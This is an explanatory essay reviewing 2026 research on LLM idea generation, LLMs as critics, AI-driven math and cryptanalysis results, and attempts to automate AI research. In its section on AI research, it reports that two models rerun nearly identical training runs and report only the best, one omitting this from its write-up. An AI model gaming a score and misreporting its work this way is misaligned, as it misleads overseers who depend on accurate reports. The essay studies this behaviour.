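Sato (2026), in *ReMIND*, tested a loop inspired by dreaming sleep that combines pairs of concepts, though Sato chose the pairs. One model writes a conventional answer about the pair. A second answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. A judge extracts the most novel idea from the second answer, and the first model writes it up. Sato used four open models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Novelty scores rose for many combinations of models when the concepts were time and space, less consistently for the periodic table and tarot, and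 hardly at all for aperiodic tiling and traditional craft. GPT-5.2 gave all the scores, and Sato acknowledges that using an LLM to grade LLMs is circular.

In one of Sato's own examples, a model running at an extreme temperature wrote that the relation between time and space resembles a pulley driving "a clockwise rotation of geodesics". The judge picked this out as the central idea, the first model turned it into a fluent speculative theory, and GPT-5.2 gave the result the highest possible score for novelty. The theory is novel, but there is no sign that it means anything about physics.

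### Can an LLM recognise a good idea?

The largest test of LLMs as critics is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle behind each one, and had 26 LLMs propose hypotheses without seeing the preprint's own. The scientists who wrote the preprints then rated the proposals for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and said how willing they would be to adopt them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

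Three models then rated the same hypotheses: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models also scored almost everything somewhat above the middle of the scale. If a loop saved whatever scored above a cutoff, a small change in the cutoff could let in nearly everything or nearly nothing.

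Training a model on the scientists' ratings helped. Bao and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, and tested it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. It picked the higher-rated one 62 to 69% of the time, depending on the field and the measure, where guessing would give 50%. Two peer reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two submissions was better 61% of the time. The trained model therefore looks about as good as a human reviewer, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers were judging other people's full papers, while the scientists were judging short hypotheses about their own research. The scientists also rated ideas resembling their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, and a model trained on their ratings may learn the same bias.

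Even 69% accuracy is far below what the loop requires. Suppose the critic's scores for valuable and worthless ideas follow bell curves of equal width, and a valuable idea outscores a worthless one 69% of the time. If the cutoff lets through 1% of the worthless ideas, it will let through only about 5% of the valuable ones, compared with 99% in the earlier cost example. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the test pairs were closely matched and a real discovery might stand out more, but it gives an idea of how much the critic would have to improve.

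The problem seems to persist in newer models. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, gave models the background papers behind published computer-science research and asked each for five research questions. They then compared the best of the five with the question the human authors had pursued. In a sample of 50 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated GPT-5.5's question less obvious in 82% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 52%. Two human experts, who didn't know which question was which, favoured the human authors' question in 78% and 56% of cases.

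The experts disagreed with each other fairly often, and the human questions set a high standard because they came from well-cited papers. Still, the experts' explanation was useful. They said that many of the generated questions seemed to address a research gap but were really small adjustments to one of the background papers. When Sinhahajari and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro score this narrowness directly, it did rate GPT-5.5's questions as more tied to their sources than the human questions. A daydreaming critic might therefore do better with specific questions about an idea's faults than with a general request to rate its novelty.

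### Learning scientific taste

Another approach is to train the critic on how often real papers were cited. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited far more than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Their best model, built on a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, was right 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7% before training. It did equally well on papers published after the training period, and the training still helped when the two papers had closely matched topics or shared an author.

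This result is much better than Bao and colleagues', but the task is easier because a large difference in citations is a clearer signal than one scientist's preference between two hypotheses. GPT-5.4 Thinking reached 81.6% without special training, which suggests that general progress in LLMs may improve this skill as much as training on citations does. The papers were also all finished research that somebody had thought worth writing up. Most of a daydreaming loop's ideas would never get that far, and learning to tell influential papers from ordinary ones doesn't train a model to reject nonsensical ideas.

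Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. A panel of three LLMs preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the result shows that the trained model learned to produce ideas that LLM judges prefer, but not whether those ideas are better. Gwern's worry about a self-adversarial search raises that question.

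Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, used the citation judge to evaluate a Qwen3-8B model they had trained to write research proposals in several steps. At each step, the model chooses to search the literature, stage a debate, challenge an assumption or write. For the first three, it also chooses how far to depart from the obvious approach. The model received only the title of a government research grant, and the team compared its proposals with plans that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the funded projects.

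GPT-5.1 rated the trained model's proposal as more original 56% of the time. For a version that had learned to vary only its temperature, the figure was 20%, so making word choice more random was a poor substitute for learning when to try something unusual. Randomness did help early in training, when the program sometimes replaced the model's chosen action with a random one. Without these swaps, the finished model proposed a narrower range of research. Chance has a smaller role here than in Gwern's hypothesis, because it provides experience to learn from and the model makes its own choices afterwards. On predicted citations, the trained model's proposals beat the plans based on funded research only 30% of the time.

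## How do AI systems make discoveries in 2026, and what does that mean for automating AI research?

The essay's premise, that LLMs had made no notable discoveries, no longer holds. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder found that 32 of the 100 open mathematics problems mentioned most in papers were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

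djbinder found that counterexamples, where a single odd case is enough, made up only about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

Gwern wanted a process that finds connections without being given a question. The best-documented results of 2026 all began with a question, so they don't settle whether he was right about what LLMs lacked in 2025.

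### How the results came about

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two cases in unusual detail. In the first, a researcher had the model Claude Mythos Preview look for an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, and found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

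Earlier work had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but not whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find. Mythos found such a symmetry, though one copy of the model had rejected the key idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas. The model wrote code that carried out the attack, so the attack was fairly easy to check.

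The second case concerned AES, a widely used cipher. The researcher wanted a better attack on a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, since cryptographers often study weakened versions. At first the model made no serious attempt, on the grounds that AES was too well studied for anyone to find something new. The researcher told it to look for new ideas anyway, and later to keep working on AES when it proposed switching to a different cipher. After about a week and a billion tokens of output, again at a cost of about $100,000, it had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

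Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Two researchers, neither a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. This is some evidence against Gwern's assumption that recognising a good idea is easier than producing one. The search also shows that a little human direction can matter a lot. The researcher sent only three substantive messages during the main part of the search, but without them the model would probably have worked on easier attacks or another cipher.

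OpenAI's results of October 6 involved far less work per problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published results on 372 of them. About 63% of these were full solutions, and another 27% solved special cases. An average result took about three hours of computation, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total including failures was about $1,000 to $11,000 per published result. Nearly all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

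For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days it had withdrawn three of the other proofs or formal claims and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for advanced mathematics. An LLM critic in a daydreaming loop has no comparable way to check a medical hypothesis.

### Known ideas, newly connected

Many of these results look like what Patel asked for. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, notes that the HAWK attack extends well-known tools that were "lying around" and uses no fundamentally new mathematics. Swanson's discovery about fish oil was similar in that it needed only what specialists had already published.

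OpenAI's model also proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern the spacing of the primes. The result was an important step toward the Riemann hypothesis but did not prove it. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

Some connections crossed fields. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he was stunned to find a favourite trick of his in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods.

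So LLMs can connect distant ideas without a separate daydreaming process. But a stated problem makes the search much easier. If the problem supplies one side of each pair, a store of a million items leaves only a million pairs to try, and the cost of a full pass falls from the earlier $500 million to $1,000. Real proofs combine many ideas, so the actual saving is hard to estimate. Still, the easier search helps explain why directed search, which tries many answers to a problem someone has already stated, succeeded first. A stated problem also gives the critic a clear test, such as whether a proof settles the conjecture.

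### Discoveries nobody asked for

Choosing and stating problems can take a lot of work. Google and OpenAI have used LLMs to work on questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which Thomas Bloom collected on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. An AI system that solves a problem from this list benefits from that work.

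The philosopher Toby Ord argues that there is very little evidence yet that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas of mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quotes Ord and replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, without these abilities. Both points are right, and together they suggest that solving famous problems depends less on asking good questions than one might have thought.

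Daydreaming may matter more once the famous problems run out. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that people are mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If he is right, a process that produces worthwhile new questions becomes more valuable as directed search improves. This is a better argument for daydreaming in 2026 than the one Gwern made in 2025, because it doesn't depend on LLMs being unable to make discoveries.

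The HAWK and AES attacks and OpenAI's 372 results are not examples of unprompted discovery. After the first two attacks, Anthropic broadened its search and found practical attacks on weakened versions of two other ciphers, LEA and Serpent. This came closer to open-ended exploration, but the goal was still to break ciphers. Unprompted discoveries would also be easy to overlook, because if an agent notices something useful while working on an assigned problem, people will probably describe it as a step towards the solution.

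### Earlier systems that resembled the loop

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, announced in December 2023, came close to daydreaming, although Gwern later wrote that no LLM system did anything like it. FunSearch keeps a store of short programs for solving a problem. In each round, it typically draws two of them and prompts an LLM to write an improved version. It then runs the new program, scores the result, and stores the program if it works. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a larger cap set (a collection of points with no three in a line) than any previously known.

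This is almost exactly the daydreaming loop. The important differences are that every program in the store addresses the same problem and that FunSearch draws high-scoring programs more often. FunSearch also found better rules for bin packing than the standard ones. Ono Filho's experiment on bin packing, which didn't feed good programs back in, produced more varied programs but no better ones. FunSearch is therefore some evidence that feedback makes the loop useful, at least when running a program shows how good it is.

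AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended the method to larger programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires. Gwern's claim is still correct if "like this" means sampling unrelated facts without a task, but the mechanism he proposed already existed and had made discoveries.

Researchers had also tried background thinking. In *Sleep-time Compute* (April 2025), Lin, Snell and colleagues had an LLM study a text before anyone asked about it and write down inferences that might be useful later. On math problems split into background text and a question, this cut the computation needed at answer time to about a fifth for the same accuracy.

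The method helped most when the text made the question predictable. It prepares answers to likely questions about material the user has provided, whereas daydreaming is supposed to find answers to questions that nobody would think of. A model could do both while idle, but success at one is little evidence that it would succeed at the other.

### Who pays, and who can copy

Gwern predicted that if daydreaming worked, only power users, researchers and autonomous agents would pay for it. AI companies would spend billions of dollars on it and use the results as private training data for small, cheap models. They would reserve the expensive models for work like research and development.

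Gwern was right that research would attract heavy spending. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports up to $23,000 a day. But this money pays for agents that work on assigned tasks. Gwern had suggested that LLMs were cheap partly because they didn't do long-running work, and companies have since found plenty of reasons other than daydreaming to pay for such work.

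The prediction about training data also has partial support. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes a study he funded that compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, and the main improvements were in filtering text and generating synthetic data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. So expensive models help make cheaper ones, but neither case shows that companies train on ideas from random recombination.

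Gwern also thought daydreaming would protect companies from distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. A rival can copy answers only to the questions it asks, and with daydreams "you don't know what to ask about".

This protection is probably weak for anything a company sells. Suppose a model had discovered the fish oil treatment for Raynaud's syndrome by daydreaming. A rival could ask the obvious question, what might help with Raynaud's, and a useful model would mention fish oil. Asking one question about each of a million topics takes a million questions, while asking about every pair takes about 500 billion. If the model reveals its discovery only to people who already suspect it, customers won't benefit much from it either.

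A company could keep the discovery secret for its own use, but even secrecy may not protect it for long. Tao observes, in a passage Willison quotes, that a mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI-powered effort to solve it first. Rivals who know roughly where a discovery lies can replace daydreaming with directed search, which takes much less compute. OpenAI's mathematics release suggests a different way to keep an advantage. The company published hundreds of results but the prompts for only ten, as Leech and colleagues note, so rivals could read the proofs without learning much about how to produce more.

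### Hidden capability and the speed of takeoff

In 2025, a reader on the forum LessWrong concluded from the essay that if insight is expensive, AI companies will use their most capable systems internally and the public will see cheaper ones. On this view, people may keep arguing that AI can't have insights after it does, and governments may not realise how far it has advanced.

The first part has held up reasonably well. Unreleased models produced both OpenAI's October results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the companies publicised these results heavily, and Patel describes them as a way to "hype up future model releases". A company has less reason to publicise a better way of training models, so the worry about secrecy is more plausible for training methods than for mathematics.

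The same reader expected daydreaming to have two opposite effects on takeoff, the period when AI might improve very quickly by contributing to its own development. Its cost would slow takeoff, since AI would have to be expensive before it could become cheap. But many copies of a model could daydream at once, which could speed up fields limited mainly by a lack of ideas. Cole Wyeth objected that the known examples of LLM insight were weak, which was fair in 2025. After the discoveries of 2026, that objection no longer holds for directed search, but those discoveries don't show that daydreaming is the route to faster progress.

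### Can AI do AI research?

The most direct test of whether AI can invent new training methods gave poor results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time and told them to invent a technique for the later stages of training. The group compared the models' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

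GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best ones. This makes a useless method look good, because the best of ten runs that differ only by chance will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol didn't mention its own in its write-up. This is an example of the self-adversarial search that Gwern worried about, and it happened with a numerical score as the critic rather than an LLM's opinion.

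Newer models, which had probably learned about the human method in training, did better but still didn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. If so, a daydreaming loop would address only part of the problem. The test covers only one invention, though, and models were improving quickly. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also saw no fundamentally new method from its agents in a different research test, run without internet access. The agents won by using ingredients similar to those in the existing literature.

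AI is more useful for research tasks that someone has already defined. By September, OpenAI had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, according to its report *Research acceleration* (2026). In a second report in November, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successes on tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

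People at OpenAI still choose research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Anthropic said in June that humans made a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in some of its work, according to The Decoder. Even a few human decisions can be decisive, as the three messages in the AES project were.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) from the independent evaluator METR also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had earlier spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded, according to Patel, that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year before, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI.

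Evidence like this changed Patel's mind. Earlier in 2026 he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He returned to his old question and wrote that AI was now doing "search-and-match discovery" on a huge scale in mathematics.

He thinks AI research suits this kind of search even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a long list of proofs is worth less to them than a good new concept. AI companies mostly want methods that work, and can measure whether they do. His example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern LLMs. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, since its central component, attention, was already known.

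This argument leaves little need for daydreaming, because the goal is fixed in advance and the useful ideas are in neighbouring fields. But in the transformer example we already know the answer, so it is easy to see which parts to combine, just as it was easy for zby to choose the right ingredients for Gwern's idea.

Cindy Wu, responding to Patel on X, raised the harder problem of turning a vague goal like intelligence into a measure that models can't exploit, and creating the data to train for it. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that improvements in learning methods tend to be general, so a real advance should show up on many measures. On data, he points to his study, since AI researchers can develop better filtering and synthetic data without expertise in other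 fields.

Another commenter, who uses AI at work every day, said he saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that their inability to learn on the job holds them back. Learning on the job is the other ability that Gwern thought LLMs lacked. Patel's forecast doesn't require anyone to solve this problem first, because he expects models that are unusually good at AI research to produce the more general abilities afterwards.

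His answer on measurement is only partly convincing. Checking several measures would make it harder to pass off a lucky result as an advance, but Epoch AI's test shows that agents will exploit chance when they can. Experiments also use a lot of GPU time. If each one takes ten hours, a budget of 3,000 hours allows only 300, whereas a daydreaming loop might need 100,000 attempts to find one valuable idea. An automated researcher would therefore have to be good at choosing which ideas to test, and Prime Intellect found that models differed greatly at this.
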